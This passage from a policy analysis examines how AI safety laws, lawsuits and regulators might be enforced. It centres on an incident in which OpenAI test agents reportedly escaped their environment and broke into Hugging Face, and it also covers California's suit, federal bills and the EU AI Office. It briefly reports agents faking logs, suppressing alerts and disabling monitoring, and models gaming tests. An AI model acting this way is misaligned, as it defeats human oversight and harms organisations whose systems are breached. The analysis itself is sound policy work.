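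State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the incident. That seems likely, because it would have made developers report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of serious harm, even if no one had been hurt. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, but an audit would have prevented the attack only if the auditor had examined the test environment and OpenAI had fixed what the auditor found.

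### What the publicity changed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude had reached the internet through a connection someone had left open, and had then got into the systems of real organisations. In July KQED had warned that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and others didn't mean they had had no incidents. Within weeks, Meta disclosed an incident similar to Anthropic's.

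Supporters of disclosure hope for this kind of pressure, where one company's openness makes it harder for others to stay quiet. But it began because Hugging Face caught the intruders and spoke up. If the agents had targeted an organization with weaker monitoring, the reviews might never have started.

Publicity also seems to have led OpenAI to make disruptive changes. The company stopped the tests involved and said it had completely redesigned its testing environment. In August it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. No statute required these steps. OpenAI may have acted out of alarm or to protect its reputation, and its own account isn't enough to establish which.

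The outside review had serious limits. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could study only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards and response had worked. They could therefore explain a good deal about the agents but very little about the company's management. Under SB 53, a developer can decide whether to admit outside investigators and what to let them ask.

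A deeper problem for disclosure is that a developer may not know what its models are doing. Rost argues that publication works well against trade secrecy but stops being effective once an AI system can recognise and game its tests. The Hugging Face case partly supports this, since the agents faked some of their logs and OpenAI missed or ignored the warning signs. But although the records had not led anyone to stop the attack, they were good enough for researchers to reconstruct much of the agents' behaviour within weeks.

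### The attorney general's investigation

State attorneys general did not need an SB 53 report to question OpenAI. In August a coalition of them demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Members of Congress had also asked for key records and got little. In September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation, and on September 30 he served OpenAI with a subpoena, which he described as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents.

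Under a reporting law, the developer first decides whether an event meets the definition, whereas an official with a subpoena chooses the questions and can ask a judge to order the company to answer them. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the lawsuit that followed. At least 54 incidents, or about two-thirds, had therefore not been made public.

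The figure doesn't show how serious those incidents were. Some may have been trivial, and OpenAI's representative had warned the Assembly in August that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings. Bonta says the company refused to give him details of all the incidents it knew about.

On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business arm. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

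OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the company's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins, so OpenAI has a point about fairness. But neither is known to have had close to 80 incidents, and Bonta could still sue them later.

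### Why the suit rests on older laws

The complaint's caption cites two legal grounds, neither of which is SB 53. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is *public nuisance*, an old doctrine against interfering with rights shared by a whole community, such as by blocking a road or polluting a river.

The older laws let Bonta avoid two possible disputes over SB 53's definitions. He accuses OpenAI of ignoring its internal policies and misleading the public. SB 53 forbids similar conduct, since a large developer may not break its published framework or make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But an internal policy may not be part of the published framework, and OpenAI could argue that its assurances about test environments concerned ordinary security, not catastrophic risk.

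They also offer better remedies than SB 53's fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the practices he considers unlawful, remove the danger they create, and give up any profits it made from them. He can still try to use SB 53 in this case, because violating another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

The fines he is asking for could turn out to be tiny or enormous. The maximum under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be

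$2,500 × 80 × 2 defendants = $400,000

If the judge instead counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement, a million customers would raise the maximum to $5 billion. Judges can award far less than the maximum. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than most fines, because it could delay new products.

SB 53 may still help Bonta get evidence. His office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, and the law's whistleblower clause could protect a safety engineer who reported the undisclosed incidents to him.

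A false statement is also easier to prove than an unsafe practice, which helps Bonta's case. If OpenAI told the public that it monitored its tests constantly, Bonta only has to show that it didn't.

### A promise at the White House

On September 29, the day before Bonta served his subpoena, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a one-page agreement with President Trump. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI) commits them to internal controls that stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, and to a team that checks the controls. It also calls for an independent outside auditor and a board committee to receive the auditor's reports, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

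The accord's written commitments go further than SB 53 in some respects. They directly address models that hack during training, and they include an outside auditor, which SB 53 does not require. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Illinois will require large developers to publish a summary of each audit from 2028, whereas under the accord the auditor answers to the company's own board. The signatories agreed only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

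Voluntary promises still have some legal weight. If a company falsely claimed that an independent auditor had checked its controls, a state attorney general could sue it for deceiving customers, on much the same theory as Bonta's. The Federal Trade Commission could also sue, but the president can now dismiss its commissioners, and its chairman helps lead the task force that Trump set up to coordinate AI policy.

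Crowell & Moring warns that the private agreement may also raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories are competitors who plan to meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. If Congress required the same precautions by statute, each company could take them without coordinating with its rivals, and developers that refused to sign the agreement would have to take them too.

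### What general law can and cannot replace

Bonta's investigation obtained a figure from OpenAI that had not become public in eight months under SB 53, even though the laws he is relying on were not written for AI. This does not make reporting laws unnecessary, because he opened his formal investigation about two months after a famous break-in, and without Hugging Face's announcement he might not have known what to ask. A duty to report every serious loss of control could have given him, or the Office of Emergency Services, a reason to start in May.

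Suits under general law are also slow. Local governments in California sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000, relying on public nuisance law, and settled for $305 million in 2019. Bonta can ask for temporary orders much sooner, but OpenAI will have replaced the models, and probably the test environment, by the time a court gives a final judgment. A suit can also depend on who holds office, because attorneys general are elected and a successor could settle the case for a small sum or drop it.

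Criminal law fits the incident badly. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose, Americans would probably call it espionage and prosecutors might eventually bring an indictment. But the main federal hacking statute generally requires intentional access, and no person at OpenAI appears to have meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face could sue for negligence and, as the victim, would easily establish standing, but it has worked with OpenAI on the investigation and may prefer to keep the relationship.

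The publicity also did not solve the underlying problem. Bonta notes in his complaint that in early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This comes closer to SB 53's deception category than the July attack did, because it apparently happened in ordinary use rather than in a test. OpenAI had to tell the state if it thought the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

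The Office of Emergency Services will publish the first figures in its 2027 report. OpenAI alone admitted to more than 80 losses of control in 2026, so if the report lists no incidents for that year, either the definition is too narrow or developers are interpreting it too much in their own favor. A dozen incidents that nobody outside the state government had heard of would mean the law had been more useful to officials than the summer's events suggest.

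## Whether a dedicated AI regulator would bind better

California's attorney general opened his investigation of OpenAI only after the Hugging Face break-in. A permanent regulator with its own inspectors might have started investigating in May, when the early warning signs appeared. Several proposals in Congress would create one. They differ widely in the powers they would give the regulator over companies, but all would put it under the president, and they would do little to restrain federal agencies.

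### Five federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Trahan revised it in November, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and with the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft in Congress, and Politico published it in October.

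| Proposal | What it asks of developers | Who checks them | How the government could stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside assessment, without binding federal safety standards | Licensed private evaluators | Commerce Department can block it | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Private evaluators | Refuse approval | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Meet federal safety standards before internal or public use | Government staff inside the company | Commerce secretary can block it | Survive |
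| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence; a pause on advanced development | A new cabinet-level agency | Prosecute; supervise the destruction of a banned system | Not mentioned in the sponsors' summary |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside assessment | Evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | Overridden for frontier AI |

Four of the five rely on the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. The president could also dismiss the head of the agency that Sanders and Casar propose.

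Sanders and Casar would punish violators with prison and the "corporate death penalty". The July version of FRONTIER provided civil or criminal penalties for noncompliant companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* puts the civil penalty in an earlier draft at $1 million per violation, no more than California's maximum. An emergency order would be a much greater threat to a large developer. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

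Hashim and colleagues compare three bills and describe a liability regime only for SAFE. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position might recover its losses without proving that the developer was careless. SAFE would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research.

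FRONTIER's evaluators would have to apply an unusual test. Under the July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer has done enough about catastrophic risk if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the risk that remains. In its simplest form, a model passes when

*B* > *q* × *C*

where *B* is the expected benefit, *q* is the chance of a catastrophe and *C* is its cost. If a model should bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster, it passes as long as *q* is below 5%. One evaluator might estimate 1% and another 10%, and no existing test could show which was right. An evaluator who wants repeat business has a reason to choose the lower number.

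The bill tries to counter this by requiring the regulator to revoke an evaluator's licence if a model the evaluator verified turns out to be inadequately controlled, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Anthropic's draft has no licences to revoke. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits".

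FRONTIER's July text would also cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which fell outside California's reporting law. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model, and any theft of its weights, as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports, so they could learn of an incident even if the federal government ignored it. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, which leaves detection to the developer and its evaluators.

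These proposals would do little to bind federal agencies. FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the Federal Government", as SB 53's does. The Sanders and Casar ban may not cover agencies either, because it would apply to any "person or entity", and courts presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government. The charity in *Al-Haramain* lost its award over a similar definition. If Congress wants the ban to cover the Energy Department's laboratories, it should name federal agencies in the text.

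The proposals would also take effect at different times. SAFE would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028, a month before the next president takes office. FRONTIER's July text allowed 180 days for the main rules and at least a year for developers' frameworks. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), so any of these proposals may have to wait for his successor.

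### If the regulator does nothing

A regulator may fail to act because it is short of staff or because the president wants it to hold back. Whether the limit still binds depends on what the statute allows while the regulator is not acting.

Under the American AI Security Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in November, developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days and could take 30 more. But MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. A president who disliked the law could therefore defeat it by leaving the reviewers' posts empty.

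The MONITOR Act keeps a model off the market until it is approved. If the regulator is slow, developers lose money, so companies that would normally prefer a weak regulator will press Congress to pay for more reviewers. The Sanders and Casar pause gives them an even stronger incentive to lobby for a working regulator, since the pause lasts until the new agency is running and has written its rules.

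A dedicated regulator would still need enough reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a proposal for compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, would bind only "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". Suppose five leading developers each release 12 models or major updates a year, and a team of four needs two months to test one. Those 60 reviews would require ten teams, or 40 specialists. That is a small office by federal standards, although its staff could earn far more at the companies they test. The institute suggests that with so few developers, government testing could be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the July bill does too little to set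 up the office that would run the system.

An approval requirement also gives courts more to review. If an official approves a dangerous model, someone harmed by the approval, perhaps a competitor, can challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts usually will not review an official's decision to ignore a breach, as *Heckler v. Chaney* showed. A developer could still release a model without approval and trust the president not to enforce the law, as Apple and Google did with TikTok. But like them, it would risk enforcement by the next administration, and its customers would know that it had no licence.

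Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to new models. Trump's executive order of June 2 provided only for voluntary testing and did not authorise licensing. Approval that rests on informal pressure lasts only as long as the president is interested in it, and a company he treats unfairly has no statutory standard to hold him to.

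### Why the president would control it

Before June 2026, Congress would probably have addressed worries about presidential control by creating a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC without such a reason, and that month six justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could. They overruled a 1935 decision that had protected the same commission's members.

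Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses part of it must answer to him. An AI regulator that made rules, decided cases or sued companies would be in the same position as the FTC. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution has no clause on dismissing officials and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

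The exception for the Federal Reserve is unlikely to help a new AI regulator. The Congressional Research Service reads the separate ruling as upholding the Fed governors' protection from dismissal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which an AI regulator founded in 2027 would lack. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let a governor argue her case before dismissing her.

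Congress might instead try to protect a lower-ranking official from dismissal. In FRONTIER's July text, the commerce secretary appoints an under secretary for AI security to run the system. The Court has twice upheld limits on dismissing officials at this rank, and *Slaughter* did not settle whether those rulings survive. But even before *Slaughter*, the Court had confined the exception those rulings made to officials with limited duties and no role in making policy, and the under secretary would write rules for the whole industry. Even with a protected under secretary, the power to issue emergency orders would stay with the secretary, whom the president can dismiss.

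Voting rules are a more promising tool. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a commission to have a minimum number of members present, or to act by more than a simple majority. If a five-member commission has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to approve a powerful model, at least one member of the other party has to agree. If the president dismisses both members of the other party, the remaining three cannot approve anything, provided the statute bases the required votes on all five seats and not just the filled ones. But if the commission needed four votes to punish a company, the same dismissals would stop all enforcement. A supermajority rule therefore suits a law that forbids releasing a model without approval, but would weaken an ordinary ban.

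The ruling may leave more room for a body that monitors agencies. The Court wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". A board that could read the Pentagon's AI logs and report to Congress would not regulate private parties. The pending suit by the dismissed members of the surveillance oversight board may show whether judges accept that distinction. An AI oversight board of this kind would still have to rely on others to stop any breach it found.

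### The European Union's AI Office

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that, despite the political turn against regulation, a consensus is emerging that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The EU has gone further by giving a dedicated office the power to act on its findings.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the power to enforce them followed a year later. The AI Office can now demand documents and test a model, or have outside experts test it, with access to the source code. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine developers for breaking the rules, refusing access or supplying misleading information. These powers cover every step from detection to sanction, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fines.

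Four months is too short to judge how the office will use these powers. The Commission's record with other technology laws suggests contested cases will be slow. It opened a formal case against the social network X in December 2023 under the EU's law on online platforms, and fined the company €120 million two years later. A developer could replace a model several times in that period. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

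Some companies responded before the EU's AI Office could fine anyone. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed a voluntary code on how to meet the AI Act's duties. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The prospect of enforcement may have persuaded the signatories, but signing added little burden, because the duties applied to them anyway and the code gave them an easier way to show compliance.

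The companies that the EU's AI Office regulates cannot dismiss its head, but the European Commission can overrule the office's staff for political reasons. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, whose government has attacked European technology rules. In December 2025, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed those rules, from entering the country.

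The AI Act excludes military and national security uses, so the office could not enforce anything like Slotkin's bill. However, an independent enforcer, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees the EU's own institutions under the act. It can fine them up to €1.5 million for a forbidden use of AI, and only the Court of Justice can remove the Supervisor from office.

An independent enforcer can make an agency's breach public and force legislators to defend it, but legislators can still legalise what the agency did. The police agency Europol had stored large amounts of data about people with no established link to crime. In January 2022 the Supervisor ordered it to delete such data once it was more than six months old. That June, before Europol had to finish, EU legislators changed the law to let it keep much of the data. The Supervisor sued, but a court dismissed the case as inadmissible.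 Congress had similarly changed the law in 2008 to let the NSA's wiretapping continue.

### New York's two enforcers

New York divides the work under its RAISE Act between the new office in the Department of Financial Services and the attorney general. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James created a unit to lead her office's enforcement of the act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit will also provide technical expertise for other investigations. James's office has encouraged employees of AI companies to file complaints.

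The head of the financial regulator works for the governor, but voters elect the attorney general, and neither the president nor an AI company can dismiss her. *Slaughter* concerns only the federal executive, so state attorneys general may now be the closest thing the United States has to independent enforcers against AI developers.

Congress could let state attorneys general enforce a federal AI law. It has already let them sue under the federal statute on children's online privacy and, since 2009, under the health privacy rules. An AI statute with the same clause would set one national standard and let 50 officials outside the president's control enforce it. Some would use the power for publicity, and several might sue one company over the same conduct. Congress could reduce the duplication by having them join a single case.

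A federal law that overrides state rules would do the opposite. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that FRONTIER originally barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. Judges may find that hard to apply if, for example, a state sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but defines fewer events as incidents.

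Without such a law, the federal government can also pressure states. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker one based on giving people notice. The state had already postponed the original law, so the suits may only have sped up a change that was coming anyway.

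### The case against a regulator

A regulator that finds a problem may not act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve had the expertise, legal power and independence that people want for an AI regulator, but it had not forced the bank to fix the problems in time.

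A regulator can also come to depend on the company it oversees. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and Boeing misled the agency about the plane's flight-control software. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. AI developers likewise know their models far better than any official does. SAFE's embedded evaluators would see more than outsiders do, but they might grow reluctant to accuse people they see every day, or hope to work for the company later, so the government should rotate them.

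The industry group NetChoice objects that FRONTIER's audits and data sharing could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner. That risk grows as more evaluators and offices hold the same documents, although the developers already share some of this material with outside testers.

A president can use a regulator against a company he dislikes. Anthropic lost defence business when the Pentagon blacklisted it, but it could still sell Claude to everyone else. With FRONTIER's emergency power, an administration could stop a developer from using its own model. Anthropic's draft guards against this by requiring the Commerce Department to go to a judge, who would not defer to the department and would have to consider how a halt might harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worries more about rules being enforced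 against itself than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

That fear is reasonable after 2026, but a dangerous model could do damage before a full hearing ends. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, also points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Congress could let the secretary halt a model immediately but have the order expire after 14 days unless a judge extends it. Temporary restraining orders in federal court work roughly this way.

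Regulation may also entrench the largest companies. If an audit costs $5 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue can easily afford it, but a start-up might have to abandon its model. FRONTIER's July text largely avoids this problem. Its annual compliance audits apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. The evaluators' deeper assessments start at $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue. For a company at the lower spending threshold, a $5 million audit would be 1.5% of its average annual AI spending.

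The under secretary could raise those thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model for $300 million, the audit requirement would not apply until Congress changed the law.

### Enforcement without a regulator

Congress could also divide enforcement among people who already have a reason to do it. Each design below provides for some of the five steps: detection, attribution, a ruling, a sanction and obedience to the ruling.

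| Design | Steps it supplies | Reach over developers | Reach over federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private suits | Ruling, sanction and obedience; detection and attribution if the victim can identify who did it | Good once someone suffers harm | Limited by standing, secrecy and immunity |
| Rewards for informants | Detection and attribution | Good if the penalties are large | Weak, especially for classified work |
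| State enforcement | All five | Good if Congress does not override it | Only suits over an injury to the state |
| Duties on cloud and chip suppliers | Detection and attribution; suppliers can also cut off service | Good for developers that rent | Large training runs on rented machines |
| Funds that lapse without certification | Detection and an automatic sanction | Contractors and grant recipients | Good if the certifier is honest |

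Two bills would strengthen private suits. Crowell & Moring reports that the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. A victim such as Hugging Face has standing, evidence and a motive to sue. But ordinary damages only cover the victim's loss. If a break-in costs $3 million to clean up, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could pay for a hundred of them with 0.6% of that. Private suits also do little about a skipped safety test, because nobody is injured until something goes wrong.

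An informant can reveal the skipped test before then. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. Under the same rules, a $1 million fine under SB 53 would be too small to qualify, and even 30% of it would be a poor return for an engineer who risks a career. With a fine of $1.5 billion, the EU's maximum for the company with $50 billion in revenue, the reward would be $150 million to $450 million, so large penalties improve detection as well as deterrence.

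Rewards for informants work poorly against agencies, because an agency pays no fine that an informant could share. Inspectors general may pay federal employees up to $10,000 for disclosures that save the government money, but stopping unlawful surveillance may save nothing. Congress could set a fixed award for revealing an unlawful use of AI. Informants who work on classified systems would also need someone they could lawfully report to.

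Cloud providers could detect a forbidden training run without an informant, because they would notice a customer whose run of 10^27 operations tied up 100,000 chips for months. If the law required the provider to report and stop the run, enforcement could begin before the model existed. The Chip Security Act would put a narrower reporting duty on chip sellers.

Requiring computing suppliers to report developers' training runs works less well when the supplier and the developer share an interest. Google trains models on its own chips in its own data centres, while Microsoft and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in developers that use theirs. Smaller customers can split a run among several providers, none of which sees the total. Someone also has to read the reports, though a duty limited to very large training runs would produce far fewer than the 4 million-plus reports of suspicious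 activity that US banks and other financial firms file each year.

Suppliers can do less to help enforce limits on surveillance, because on a classified network they may know how much computing an analyst uses but not whose messages the model is reading. Congress could instead make an agency's funding for an AI system lapse every six months unless someone certifies that the agency has obeyed the law. Nobody would have to sue or prosecute to stop the funding. Without the certification, contracting officers would lose their authority to pay, and the Antideficiency Act would apply if they paid anyway.

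In the 1980s, Congress made military aid to El Salvador depend on President Reagan certifying every six months that the Salvadoran government was making progress on human rights. He first did so in January 1982, a day after American newspapers reported that Salvadoran soldiers had massacred hundreds of villagers at El Mozote. He certified three more times, and the aid continued. When Congress voted to extend the requirement in 1983, he let the bill die without his signature.

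An AI law would therefore need a certifier who does not want the programme to continue. An inspector general has access to the files but little protection from dismissal. The GAO is outside the president's control, but a rule letting it cut off an agency's money would invite a challenge under the 1986 decision that denied its head executive power. Congress could avoid that problem by having the GAO report on compliance and then voting on the money itself. Funding would stop unless both chambers approved it, so an agency that withheld its logs would need a majority in each to keep its system funded.
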